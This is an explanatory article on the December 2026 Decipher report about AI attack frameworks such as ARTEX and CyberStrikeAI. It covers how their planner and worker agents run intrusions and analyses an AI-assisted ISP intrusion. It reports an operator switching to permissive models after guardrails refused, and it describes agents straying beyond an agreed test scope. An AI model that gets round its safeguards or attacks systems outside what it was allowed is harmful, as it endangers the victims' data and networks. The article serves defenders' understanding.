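# ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI in Decipher's December 2026 report on AI framework intrusions

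## What Decipher reported

On 2 December 2026 the journalist Dennis Fisher reported in Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* that attackers had adopted AI attack frameworks as key tools. An AI attack framework is software that connects a language model to hacking tools so that the model can plan and carry out an intrusion. Fisher named two, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, both meant for authorized security testing. ARTEX is an open-source framework that a developer called Autumn-27 released in July 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub. CyberStrikeAI is a similar platform that the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought in September 2026 and discontinued in November.

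Decipher is a computer security news site, and Fisher's short article relies on two documents. In *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, published on 1 December, the Microsoft researchers Maniath and Jasmin (2026) examine an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider, where the intruder used CyberStrikeAI. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes how attackers were using ARTEX and what traces they left.

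A month before Decipher's report, Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, had paired ARTEX with CyberStrikeAI, drawing on research by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky. On 25 November, a week before it announced an age of such attacks, Decipher ran a piece about a single campaign, headlined "Inside an AI-Powered Global Intrusion Campaign". Between the two pieces, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect government networks and critical infrastructure, issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools in the United States. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, according to Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*.

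### Penetration tests and intrusions

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Typically a company hires testers, agrees with them on which systems they may touch, and gets back a list of what to repair. A useful test has to imitate a real intruder, for example by looking for outdated software or trying weak passwords, so the testers' tools work just as well for a real intruder. The owner's permission separates a test from a crime, and a program has no reliable way to check for it.

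The FBI noted in its alert that Autumn-27 said ARTEX was for authorized testing within a defined scope. In a later notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI warned that attackers may label hostile traffic with words such as "authorized" or "security-scan", which can make it look like a test.

The FBI sorted what it knew about ARTEX by the stages of an intrusion in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The table below follows a simplified version of that order, with examples from the alert of 13 November.

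| Stage | What the intruder does | Example involving ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Looks for systems that are reachable from outside, and for their weak points | Scanning for vulnerabilities; testing what a set of cloud credentials permits |
| Initial access | Gets into a first machine or account | Use of leaked credentials, weak administrator passwords and flaws in web applications |
| Foothold | Secures a way back in | Web shells and remote-control programs |
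| Privilege escalation | Obtains wider rights, ideally an administrator's | Creation of new accounts with administrator rights |
| Internal reconnaissance | Maps the network from the inside | A listing of more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and machines |
| Lateral movement | Moves from one compromised machine to others in the same network | Attempts to reach the servers that control logins, which security software blocked |
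| Exfiltration | Copies data out of the network | Theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions |

Fisher's article is mostly about post-exploitation, which is everything after initial access. The table lists the stages in a conventional order, but real intruders skip stages, go back to earlier ones, or work on several at once, as happened at the internet service provider.

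A web shell is a script that an intruder places on a web server to run commands there. Web servers run scripts to build the pages that visitors see, so the intruder can use the web shell by sending it requests, much as a visitor requests a page. Many websites use the programming language PHP, so many web shells are written in it, including the ones at the provider.

Command and control (C2) is the channel through which an intruder directs compromised machines. The compromised machine often connects out to the intruder's server, because firewalls tend to restrict incoming traffic more than outgoing traffic. If the network blocks that outgoing connection too, the intruder has to find another route, such as through a neighbouring machine that can still reach the internet.

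### Language models and agents

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. It can explain how to scan a network, but it needs other software to run the scan. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. An agent can arrange meetings if it is connected to a calendar and an email account, or probe a server if it is connected to a vulnerability scanner and a command line.

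CISA calls this kind of software "agentic offensive frameworks", and its alert lists Cairn, PentAGI and HexStrike alongside ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), a person gives the framework a goal, and the software plans how to reach it, operates the hacking tools and uses each result to decide what to try next. It can work on many targets this way at once.

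In practice, an agent differs from an ordinary script in how it handles errors. If a login fails, a script does whatever it was programmed to do in that case, or stops or moves on if it has no instructions for it. An agent adds the error message to the text from which its model generates the next action, which might be trying another account name or another route. The agent can therefore respond to errors nobody foresaw, though its response may be a bad one.

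### Why the FBI writes "super intelligence"

In the alert that Fisher cites, the FBI describes ARTEX as passing its commands to "specialized super intelligence (SI) agents". In debates about the future of AI, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The FBI is not claiming that ARTEX has such an intellect.

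On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) published the same day. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that federal agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. The order gives the new term the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This would probably include spam filters. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) confirms that the FBI's wording follows from the order.

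According to the alert, ARTEX has no model of its own and relies on outside ones. The most common models on the attackers' installations that investigators examined were from the Flash family of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI attributes their popularity partly to their relatively low cost. The alert's term "super intelligence agents" therefore includes these inexpensive models.

Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of several federal departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. The executive order also starts work on a new legal definition, so "SI" could later take on a narrower meaning. For now, readers can safely take "SI" to mean "AI" in FBI and CISA statements. In the FBI's 5 December warning of a shift towards "SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks", the informative words are "largely automated".

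### Four claims, and what they rest on

Fisher describes in detail one intrusion involving CyberStrikeAI, adds an official alert about ARTEX, and draws a general conclusion. The article does little to connect the two frameworks beyond remarking that ARTEX is similar. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) gives a better reason to treat them together. It reports that the intruder behind the attack on the provider later replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX on the same infrastructure, so at least that attacker could use one framework in place of the other.

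Fisher's broadest claim is that the frameworks have become "key assets in many malicious campaigns". Attackers undoubtedly use them. The FBI has traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August 2026, against organizations in ten sectors from banking to law. Fisher retells a single case from Microsoft's analysis, but according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), the company saw similar habits in seven more intrusions. The words "key" and "many" are harder to check, because that would require knowing what share of all intrusions involve a framework and how much worse the attackers would have done without it. Official figures are scarce, and Greig's report on CISA's alert, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026), notes that an agency spokesperson would not give the number of federal agencies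 affected.

Fisher writes that ARTEX's developer removed the framework from GitHub soon after adversaries began abusing it, which is too kind to the developer. By the FBI's dates, the abuse had started by August, at least five weeks before the removal on 8 October. The removal followed public reports of the abuse.

Fisher also writes that the frameworks "compress the window between initial compromise and data exfiltration". At the provider, the intruder was querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command that Microsoft recovered, and had web shells on three more servers within 13 minutes. These times are short, but they don't quite measure the window Fisher describes. Querying records inside a network is a step short of copying them out. The timings also start at the first recovered command, and Microsoft cautioned, in a passage Fisher quotes, that they leave out any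 earlier preparation. Showing that a framework shortens an intrusion would also require knowing how long a comparable intrusion takes without it. The FBI's alert gives a second figure, under three hours from first targeting to privileged access in some ARTEX intrusions, but it lacks that comparison too.

Fisher also claims that the frameworks adjust to failure without the operator. In Fisher's account, CyberStrikeAI's agent monitors the output of its tools, changes their settings and tries again "without operator intervention". This describes what the software can do and doesn't establish that it did so at the provider. Microsoft did see repeated adjustments there after failed attempts, and it found that the compromised machines were in contact with a server running a CyberStrikeAI console, the web page from which an operator runs the framework. But in a statement quoted by The Hacker News,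 Microsoft added that these findings do not show how the work was divided between the operator and the AI. A person could have made some of the corrections. Fisher acknowledges this possibility, writing that a human may guide the operation while the individual steps run at machine speed.

The last claim is that the frameworks differ in kind from older tools. Fisher contrasts them with traditional command-and-control systems, which rely on "pre-scripted payloads" (a payload is the code an intruder delivers to a victim's machine). This claim is compatible with the accounts from CISA and Microsoft. CISA states in its alert that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques or the vulnerabilities targeted, and Microsoft called the techniques at the provider largely familiar. Fisher's point concerns how the next step is chosen, which can change even when the technique,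 such as installing a web shell, stays the same.

An agent that reads an error and tries something else is a real departure from a fixed script, but much less of a departure from a skilled human intruder, since people have always worked this way. A framework could work faster than that intruder and on many targets at once. It could also make some of the intruder's skill available to people who lack it, which the FBI lists among the risks of ARTEX.

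## How the two frameworks work

Before attack frameworks existed, intruders who wanted a language model's help had to describe a problem to a chatbot, copy and run the script it wrote, and paste any error message back into the chat to ask for a correction. A framework automates this exchange. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by Google researchers, reports that Google saw the most advanced attackers starting to make this change in September 2026. By mid-November, Google was warning that such frameworks had brought hackers' use of AI to "a critical inflection point" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*).

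An attack's success depends on more than the framework. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* (2026), an article from a security consultancy, distinguishes the model, the framework and the deployment. The model does the reasoning and proposes actions. The framework provides the tools, runs them, records what has happened so far and limits what the model may do. The deployment is one installation of the framework, and it determines what the agents can access, such as networks and accounts. A change to any of these can change the outcome, so a framework's name is a poor guide to how capable an attack will be.

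### ARTEX

ARTEX divides the work between a planner and several workers. The process starts when an operator gives the framework a target and an objective, according to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) by Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. The FBI says the operator can write the objective in ordinary language, which ARTEX translates into machine commands. In an authorized test, the objective might be to find out whether an outsider could read a company's customer records.

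The planner, itself an agent, breaks the objective into tasks, such as listing the company's websites or checking one of them for outdated software. Worker agents, each running its own loop, then perform the tasks with security tools, most of which are older than ARTEX and familiar to defenders. TrustedSec notes that Microsoft found a common network scanner and a browser automation program among these tools.

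ARTEX uses a shared graph to record the workers' progress, their findings and the assets they discover. The planner can respond to new entries by adding tasks or dropping ones that have become pointless. OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026), which summarizes research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists self-correction and a "think-then-act cadence" among the hallmarks of ARTEX. The cadence presumably arises because the framework has to wait for its model before each step.

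A graph in this sense is a set of linked records. The record for a web server might link to the software it runs, an account that can log in to it, and a weakness that a worker has found there.

Sharing these records makes it easier for agents to work in parallel. One worker can test a website while another goes through the company's cloud storage, and the progress entries help keep them from repeating each other's work. They can also use each other's findings, so if one worker finds a password in the cloud storage, the other can try it on the website. Neither finding has to be serious on its own, since a password and a login page are of little use separately. Italy's national incident response team has seen agents combine "even low-impact vulnerabilities" into complex chains of attack, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The team's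 warning covered several frameworks, so it isn't evidence about ARTEX's graph in particular.

Keeping findings in a graph also lets a framework give each worker only the entries that matter for its task. This helps because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and its answers tend to get worse when much of that text is irrelevant. The output of a large scan can easily exceed that limit.

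*Inside ARTEX* (2026), from the security company Check Point, examined ten ARTEX installations whose operators had mistakenly left the full databases open to the internet. According to Check Point figures reported by Gibson (2026) in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, the agents in one campaign against cryptocurrency businesses worked on 292 objectives and produced 400,791 messages and 230 findings. They averaged roughly 1,370 messages and less than one finding per objective.

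The campaign earned the attacker nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful response from an API (an interface through which programs exchange requests) for a successful theft. Such a response may only mean that the service has received and understood the request. A shared graph could make this error worse, because the planner might cross off a failed task and other workers might build on a result that didn't exist. TrustedSec points out that repeated tests make an investigation more accurate when the model uses the responses to refine or reject its hypothesis, but not when it repeats the same mistaken assumption.

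### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI's operator types requests into a chat window in a web console. Java Companion's *Exploring CyberStrikeAI* reports that the AI selects a suitable tool for the request from more than 100 penetration testing tools. According to SourcePulse's profile of the project, *CyberStrikeAI by Ed1s0nZ*, the tools come with ready-made "recipes" that operators can customize, and the framework has fallbacks for missing tools.

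According to Decipher, CyberStrikeAI first breaks a high-level objective into a planned sequence of tool runs, and it can divide the work among several agents. The agents don't have to work in a fixed order, and they change their methods in response to results while keeping the same objective.

CyberStrikeAI can also run with a single agent. A social media post quoted by Trendshift, a site that follows popular software projects, lists modes called "Deep", "Plan-Execute" and "Supervisor". The last two are common names for ways of organizing agents. In a plan-and-execute design, one agent writes a plan, others carry it out, and the plan changes as results come in. ARTEX works in a similar way. In a supervisor design, a central agent gives jobs to specialist agents one at a time and decides after each result which specialist to use next.

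The framework handles smaller problems by having an agent retry with a different setting, such as a new time limit or text encoding. Retries are useful because many failures are trivial. For example, a server may be slow to answer, and a person handling several targets might not notice for a while or might wrongly conclude that the server is unreachable.

A retry leaves the plan unchanged. If the server still doesn't answer after several attempts, the agents have to change the plan and find another route to the objective. Decipher's description of CyberStrikeAI covers both kinds of adjustment. A retry requires the model to identify what went wrong with one tool, while a change of plan requires it to assess whether the whole approach is still worth pursuing.

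CyberStrikeAI also manages web shells and command and control. An intruder with web shells on several servers has to keep track of where they are and how to reach each one. A framework that manages them can store this information with the plan and the findings, where the agents can use it. According to Decipher, this helps an intruder move from a compromised web application to other machines.

Many of the features suit authorized testing. The Hacker News quotes a description of CyberStrikeAI as connecting "planning, execution, human oversight, evidence, and replay" in an auditable workspace. Testers have to show their client what they did and how they reached each finding, and it helps if they can replay the steps for the client. Intruders don't have to report to a client, but they may still find the records useful for keeping track of several victims.

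### Command and control

The main difference between the two frameworks is that ARTEX doesn't come with a command-and-control (C2) framework, so its operators run it alongside other tools when they want lasting control of the machines they have broken into. Cisco Talos explains that operators can extend ARTEX through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. They can add any compatible tool this way, so a C2 framework is fairly easy to add.

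Talos repeatedly found ARTEX installed alongside VShell and AdaptixC2, two tools for controlling machines remotely, and GoPhish, which sends simulated phishing emails. The FBI also lists VShell and AdaptixC2 among the programs that intruders installed on victims' machines in ARTEX attacks, so at least some intruders used them in the same operations as ARTEX. Finding the programs on the same server doesn't prove that ARTEX was directing the others, because an operator could have used ARTEX to look for a way in and then taken over by hand.

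TrustedSec calls ARTEX an "offensive command-and-control platform", which seems to contradict Talos, but the two may be using the term differently. An operator directs ARTEX's agents from a console, which is command and control in a loose sense. Talos found that ARTEX lacks command and control in the narrower sense of a channel to compromised machines.

### Which models they use

Both frameworks need a language model from another supplier. According to the FBI, the models ARTEX can use include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. CyberStrikeAI works with models that accept requests in OpenAI's format, and SourcePulse gives GPT, Claude and DeepSeek as examples.

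The FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on attacker-run copies of ARTEX because they are capable, have weak guardrails and cost little. Guardrails are the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

Check Point also found mostly Chinese models on the ten installations it examined, most often DeepSeek's Flash family. Three of the ten had American models configured. Gibson reports that the researchers saw guardrails take effect only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The safeguards prevented the misuse of one model but didn't stop the campaign, because ARTEX isn't tied to any model.

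Check Point could look into only ten of the 1,608 installations it counted as live and reachable from the internet, and those ten belonged to people careless enough to expose their databases. More careful attackers might choose differently. The FBI's finding may not be independent confirmation, since its alert draws on outside research and repeats a count of exposed consoles that matches Check Point's.

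Cost is still a plausible reason for the preference. An operator whose agents produce 400,000 messages in one campaign has to pay for a model to process each one, or for computers to run a model privately, so small differences in price add up. A cheaper model that makes more mistakes can be better value if the framework catches some of the errors and retries.

Because the framework is separate from the model, an operator can also improve an old copy of the framework by connecting a better model. The same planner and workers may then succeed at tasks they failed before, without any change to the framework's code.

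### PentAGI, HexStrike AI and Hephaestus

ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI belong to a larger group of frameworks with much the same purpose. They differ in how an operator controls them and in what they include.

| Framework | How the operator controls it | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Through a web console | A planner and workers with a shared graph |
| CyberStrikeAI | Through a chat window in a web console | Built-in management of web shells and C2 |
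| PentAGI | Through a web interface that displays the chain of attack | An orchestrator with specialist agents |
| HexStrike AI | Through another AI program, such as Claude Code | A collection of tools for that program's model |
| Hephaestus | By command line and the messaging app Telegram | Heavy use of outside online services |

PentAGI is the most similar to ARTEX. Its orchestrator coordinates three specialist agents, according to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*. One gathers information, another works out how to attack, and the third runs the commands inside containers, which keep them separate from the rest of the host computer. The PentAGI documentation page *autonomous testing* adds that agents can delegate work to one another, search a long-term memory and save successful techniques, which later tests can use. Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies of PentAGI reachable from the open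 internet.

HexStrike AI instead connects through MCP to AI programs that people already use, including coding assistants. The assistant then presumably does much of the planning, while HexStrike mainly supplies the tools. This makes HexStrike the clearest example of how little one can tell about a framework's abilities from its name.

Hephaestus relies on third-party services. Talos lists search engines for internet-connected machines, services that manage leaked passwords, and services that get past CAPTCHAs. Hephaestus also uses residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Authorized testers sometimes disguise their traffic as an intruder would, but they have less need to because the system's owner has agreed to the test.

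Few studies have tested several systems on the same network, so it is hard to say how much these differences in design matter. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested ten human professionals, six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a new multi-agent framework not to be confused with ARTEX, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, though about one in five of those it submitted were invalid. Existing systems such as OpenAI's Codex did less well, which suggests that good organization around a model can make a large difference.

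### What happens when a task fails

A plan can change. Suppose, for example, that a museum hires testers to find out whether outsiders can read its member list. The operator gives the framework this objective and the museum's website as the target. The planner creates two tasks, one to examine the members' page and one to check the ticket shop for known weaknesses.

The first worker requests the members' page and receives an error message that member accounts have moved to the ticket shop. The message goes into the shared graph, and the planner replaces the failed task with a new one, to look for member details in the ticket shop. The second worker, already in the ticket shop, takes the new task and soon finds a page that shows members' names to anyone who requests it.

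A fixed script for the same test would also request the members' page and get the error. It would record a failure, then check the ticket shop for the weaknesses its author had listed. It wouldn't look for member details there unless its author had guessed that the museum might have moved its accounts and written an instruction for that case.

Suppose the error message had named an outside company that manages the museum's memberships. An agent could follow that lead just as easily, but the company never agreed to be tested. A human tester would be expected to stop and ask. A framework needs a rule that confines it to the agreed targets, and an intruder has no reason to set one. The outside company may even be a better target for an intruder. The FBI warns that agents can map which organizations trust each other and use a weaker supplier to reach a customer.

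The agent has an advantage over a script only if the error message is informative and the model understands it. If the museum's site had returned only "error", the agent would have had to guess the cause. It might have tried many things in quick succession, wasting more time than a script that gave up at once.

### Are the frameworks different in kind?

Decipher's contrast between CyberStrikeAI and traditional C2 infrastructure is slightly off, because C2 infrastructure was never meant to choose the next step. A person sent a command to a compromised machine, read the output and decided what to try next. The payload was fixed, but the person could adapt to any error. An attack framework takes over some of that person's work but still needs the C2 channel, which is why ARTEX's operators continue to use conventional C2 tools.

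Researchers at the security company Kaspersky described a campaign that used CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities. They wrote that the implant, a program that an intruder leaves on a victim's machine, "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands", The Hacker News reports. The implant may work much as it did before, but a model can now read what it sends back and propose the next command.

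Automated scanners and scripts are a fairer comparison, since they too are meant to run without a person choosing each step. The retries with changed settings are weak evidence that the frameworks differ in kind from these tools, because a script can easily double a time limit after a failure or try a list of encodings one by one. The invented museum is a better test because the agent could use information in a sentence that no programmer had foreseen, which a script could not do. To that extent, Decipher is right that the frameworks differ in kind from older automation.

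TrustedSec observes that the common workflow still begins with ordinary tools that list a target's systems and scan them for weaknesses, and that very little of the resulting network behaviour is new. The change is in the investigation that follows. A scanner might report an unusual file and leave a person to decide whether to open it, whereas an agent can open the file, find a password, and check whether the password is valid and what it gives access to.

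This follow-up used to take attackers a lot of time. TrustedSec argues that they had good economic reasons to look for flaws in widely used products, where one method could work against thousands of targets. An application that one company had built for itself could take just as long to study, and the result would be of little use anywhere else. Many such applications have never had sustained testing, and their owners were relying, often without realizing it, on attackers not having the time. Agents reduce the time attackers need to spend. The FBI likewise warns that ARTEX is good at finding and exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals and applications for employees.

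If this is right, the lower cost of attention may matter more to most organizations than whether the frameworks are different in kind. Neither source gives a figure for the savings, and agents can also waste money. TrustedSec notes that a model still needs a target it can reach, suitable tools and the necessary permissions, and that it can use "an impressive number of tokens" on a false positive. Tokens are the small units of text by which suppliers usually charge for using a model.

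## The intrusion at an internet service provider

The intrusion that Maniath and Jasmin analysed took place on servers running Linux, an open-source operating system common on web servers. Geller (2026) points out in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* that Linux also runs many devices in critical infrastructure. Microsoft hasn't named the provider or, according to ThreatRoundup, attributed the attack to any group it tracks. Microsoft also couldn't separate the operator's actions from the framework's, so "the intruder" refers to both.

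### From the first command to containment

The intruder got in through a PHP web application on a server exposed to the internet. The application let the intruder run commands on the server remotely, according to *Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). The flaw isn't public. ThreatRoundup notes that Microsoft's post gives no CVE number, the identifier for a known software flaw in a public catalogue. There may be no number, because the catalogue mostly covers products that many organizations use, and this was a custom application. TrustedSec's argument that attackers can now study software with little effort applies to applications like this one, which few attackers would once have bothered with.

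The first commands collected basic facts about the server, including which account the intruder was using and what the PHP settings prohibited. According to a Microsoft statement in The Hacker News, the intruder then concentrated on the parts of the application that handled database access rather than surveying the whole machine. This made sense for someone who wanted customer data, because an application that displays customer records has to log in to the database that holds them, so its files usually contain the password or a way to get it.

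Here the files contained both the stored credentials and the routines for decoding them. According to ThreatRoundup, the intruder read these routines, the application's security settings and its database connection details. Encoding a password gives little protection if the decoding instructions are on the same server. The intruder then used the recovered credentials with the application's own database code to query records on another machine. These queries can be hard to tell from the application's normal traffic because they come from the usual server with a valid login.

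It took more than one attempt. After failed logins, the intruder tried other accounts, other names for the database service and other routing settings. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the intruder was querying subscriber records. The Hacker News lists what they contained:

- names, addresses and telephone numbers
- account identifiers
- the locations of subscribers' connections
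- network identifiers for subscribers' equipment

The list doesn't include passwords or payment details, but an internet provider's other records can also be sensitive. An equipment identifier reveals little by itself, but combined with a name and address, it could help someone identify the household behind a particular connection. The intruder first read how the database was organized, then counted records and looked at samples, and then combined subscriber details from several sets of service records. The accounts describe queries, which can return one record or millions, so they don't establish how many people's details the intruder obtained.

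The intruder also spread to other servers in the provider's network, which Microsoft calls peers. The first server's configuration files referred to web services on other machines. The intruder sent test requests to these services, found one with a file upload function, and used it to upload a web shell. The same method worked on other servers. Thirteen minutes after the first recovered command, three peers had web shells.

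The intruder also installed native executables on the peer servers. These programs run directly on a machine, whereas a web shell depends on the web server's PHP software and may be subject to its restrictions.

Direct connections from the compromised machines to the outside failed. The intruder then found a peer server that could still make outside connections, and set it up as a relay for the other machines' traffic. A single server with looser rules can therefore undermine a network's restrictions on outgoing traffic if the restricted servers can reach it.

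Microsoft found that the data collection, the spread to peer servers and the construction of the relay overlapped in time. This would have made the intrusion harder to interrupt. For example, removing the web shells from the peer servers would not have stopped the database queries from the first server.

The intrusion ended within a few hours, when defenders contained it. Containment means stopping an intruder from going further, for instance by disconnecting the compromised machines.

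### What the clock measures

The figures in the press coverage have different starting points.

| Reported time | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 minutes | The first recovered command | Queries of subscriber records |
| 13 minutes | The first recovered command | Web shells on three peer servers |
| "Within minutes" | The failure of direct outbound connections | A working internal relay |
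| "A few hours" | The first recovered contact with the console | Containment |

The 13 minutes began with the first recovered command, when the intruder could already run commands on one of the provider's servers. They measure how quickly the intruder spread from that server, and the break-in came earlier. Faisal's headline that the tool breached the provider in 13 minutes is therefore wrong on this point, as is the title of Fadda (2026), *13 minuti per bucare un ISP* ("13 minutes to breach an ISP").

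The timings also leave out any preparation, as Microsoft cautioned. Finding the application, studying it and working out how to exploit it might have taken an hour or several months. The word "recovered" adds some uncertainty too, because investigators rely on the traces that survive, and earlier commands may have left none.

It's unclear from the commands how much the intruder had prepared. The first ones gathered basic information about the server, which someone who had already explored it wouldn't need. But a framework might run the same commands at the start of every session. The intruder then moved quickly to the database components, perhaps because they already knew the application, or perhaps because a language model had read its files quickly.

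Geller writes that the hack took "only a few hours", which is accurate, but defenders determined when it ended, so the figure reflects how quickly they responded more than how quickly the intruder worked. The few hours are also counted from the first recovered contact between a compromised machine and the console, not from the first command, so the two minute marks can't be placed exactly within them.

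Fadda includes building the relay in the 13 minutes. Microsoft's statement, quoted by The Hacker News, times the relay separately, "within minutes" of the failed connections. The relay may have been ready before or after the third web shell.

Fadda also argues that finding such a route normally takes time and manual analysis, and that the intruder here found one almost instantly. The relay was quick, but it is better evidence of persistence than of unusual skill. A competent person who already had access to several servers could also find a suitable one in minutes by testing an outside connection from each.

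Despite these qualifications, the timings matter to defenders. If the first command had set off an alert and an analyst had opened it 15 minutes later, the analyst would have faced at least four compromised servers instead of one, and the intruder would already have been reading subscriber records for several minutes.

### Adjustments after failures

Decipher singles out one retry as evidence of an "agentic loop". After a probe of a database service failed, the intruder repeated it with slightly different settings, including a little more time for the reply.

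The retry is weak evidence of such a loop, because a script or a person could have made the same change. Other adjustments at the provider are harder to attribute to a fixed script.

One involved a parser, a piece of code that picks out the useful parts of a longer text. The intruder was using it to process information about the provider's internal network, but it mishandled differences in capitalization and spacing, as well as entries that contained several addresses. According to The Hacker News, the intruder repaired it, which required someone or something to recognize what was wrong with the results and rewrite the code.

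The intruder also wrote a program for communicating with network equipment and tested it against a simulated reply, presumably before using it on the real equipment. Programmers often do this to catch mistakes early. The test shows that the intruder, despite moving so fast, wasn't just trying things at random.

The Hacker News also reports that the intruder reused findings from one task in other tasks. A framework that stores its agents' findings in one place would produce this pattern, but so would a person who kept good notes.

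A fixed script is therefore unlikely to explain the whole operation, but a skilled person or small team could have made all of these adjustments. The strongest evidence of AI involvement is where the compromised servers were connecting, followed by the combination of pace and parallel work. Microsoft concluded only that AI assisted parts of the operation.

### The link to CyberStrikeAI

Microsoft tied the case to CyberStrikeAI through an internet address that the compromised servers were communicating with. At the time, opening that address in a web browser would have shown a CyberStrikeAI console. The framework can manage web shells and command and control as well as plan an attack, so it would make sense for an operator to direct the intrusion from the same server that the victim's machines contacted.

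Contact between the provider's servers and an attacker's CyberStrikeAI server is stronger evidence than a resemblance between commands. Intruders using different tools can easily type similar commands, but such contact has few explanations other than the attacker using CyberStrikeAI against the provider's servers.

The evidence shows that the intruder controlled a copy of CyberStrikeAI and that the compromised servers were in contact with the machine hosting it. Whether CyberStrikeAI carried out the break-in is less certain, particularly since Microsoft's record begins after the intruder was already inside. A server can run several programs at once, and the operator may have used CyberStrikeAI for some steps and other software for the rest. Faisal reports that Microsoft's evidence also doesn't establish a continuous command-and-control session throughout the intrusion.

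The operator's identity is unknown. Fadda emphasizes ties between CyberStrikeAI's developer and China's Ministry of State Security. Even if Fadda is right about the developer, those ties are weak evidence of who attacked the provider, because CyberStrikeAI was open source and anyone could download it.

### "Hounded"

During the month before Microsoft published its analysis, the operator replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with a modified version of ARTEX renamed "Hounded". The intruder was using CyberStrikeAI when the provider's servers were in contact with the console, so the later switch isn't evidence that ARTEX played any part in that intrusion.

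It isn't clear why the operator switched to ARTEX. ThreatBook announced in late November that it was discontinuing CyberStrikeAI, which might have prompted the switch, but the switch could equally have come earlier that month. The operator might have preferred how ARTEX divides up work, or worried that defenders were learning to recognize CyberStrikeAI.

The operator might also have changed the name to make the console harder to find. Researchers can look for exposed consoles by searching the internet for pages that contain a framework's name or other distinctive features, and a search for the name alone could miss a renamed copy. Or the operator may simply have liked the new name.

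According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft cautioned that Hounded does not by itself link the intrusion to other ARTEX activity. Anyone with a copy of ARTEX could modify it, so two attackers who use it may be unrelated. A server that appears in both cases, or the same unusual changes to the code, would be stronger evidence of a link.

### Seven similar intrusions

Microsoft also found seven other intrusions that resembled the one at the provider. ThreatRoundup lists the victims, all of them unnamed:

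- a university
- a business school
- a national rail operator
- a company that handles telecommunications and payments
- a retailer
- a government body
- a shared hosting provider, which keeps many customers' websites on the same servers

Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026) interprets the affected machines as business and internet-facing servers, and notes that Microsoft names no industrial control equipment among them. The rail company's presence on the list doesn't mean the intruder could interfere with trains.

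Some of the seven intrusions began with custom or general web applications written in PHP or JavaScript. Others began with WebLogic, which companies use to run large business applications, or Talend, which moves data between systems. From there, the intruders targeted credentials, the systems that manage users' identities, and business data. In one case, presumably the retailer's, this included gift card information. In other cases, they requested credentials for cloud services or tried to exploit the system that issues digital certificates inside a Windows network. They also sent data out through ordinary online services for passing messages between programs, which a company may have no reason to block.

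The similarities were in how the intruders named their tasks and wrote commands. Faisal adds that they quickly used recovered credentials, made tools for specific tasks, and changed their methods after failures.

The task names are what one would expect from an attack framework, because software that runs many tasks at once needs labels to match each result to its task. A person typing one command at a time has little need for them, but ordinary automation also uses them.

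Microsoft doesn't assign the seven intrusions to one tool, one operator or one campaign. At the provider, it identified a CyberStrikeAI console that the compromised servers had contacted. It has no common console connecting the other cases, so their similarities could have several explanations. One operator might have carried out all of them. Separate operators might have used the same framework, which would name tasks the same way for each operator. Or they might have used different frameworks with the same language model, which can have a recognizable style of writing commands.

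How Microsoft found the cases also affects how much the similarities can prove. If its researchers searched their records for the labels and command patterns they had seen at the provider, every intrusion they found would share those features because the search selected for them. The quick use of credentials and the changes after failures would be better evidence, because the search wouldn't have guaranteed them. But these habits are less distinctive, and skilled human intruders have them too.

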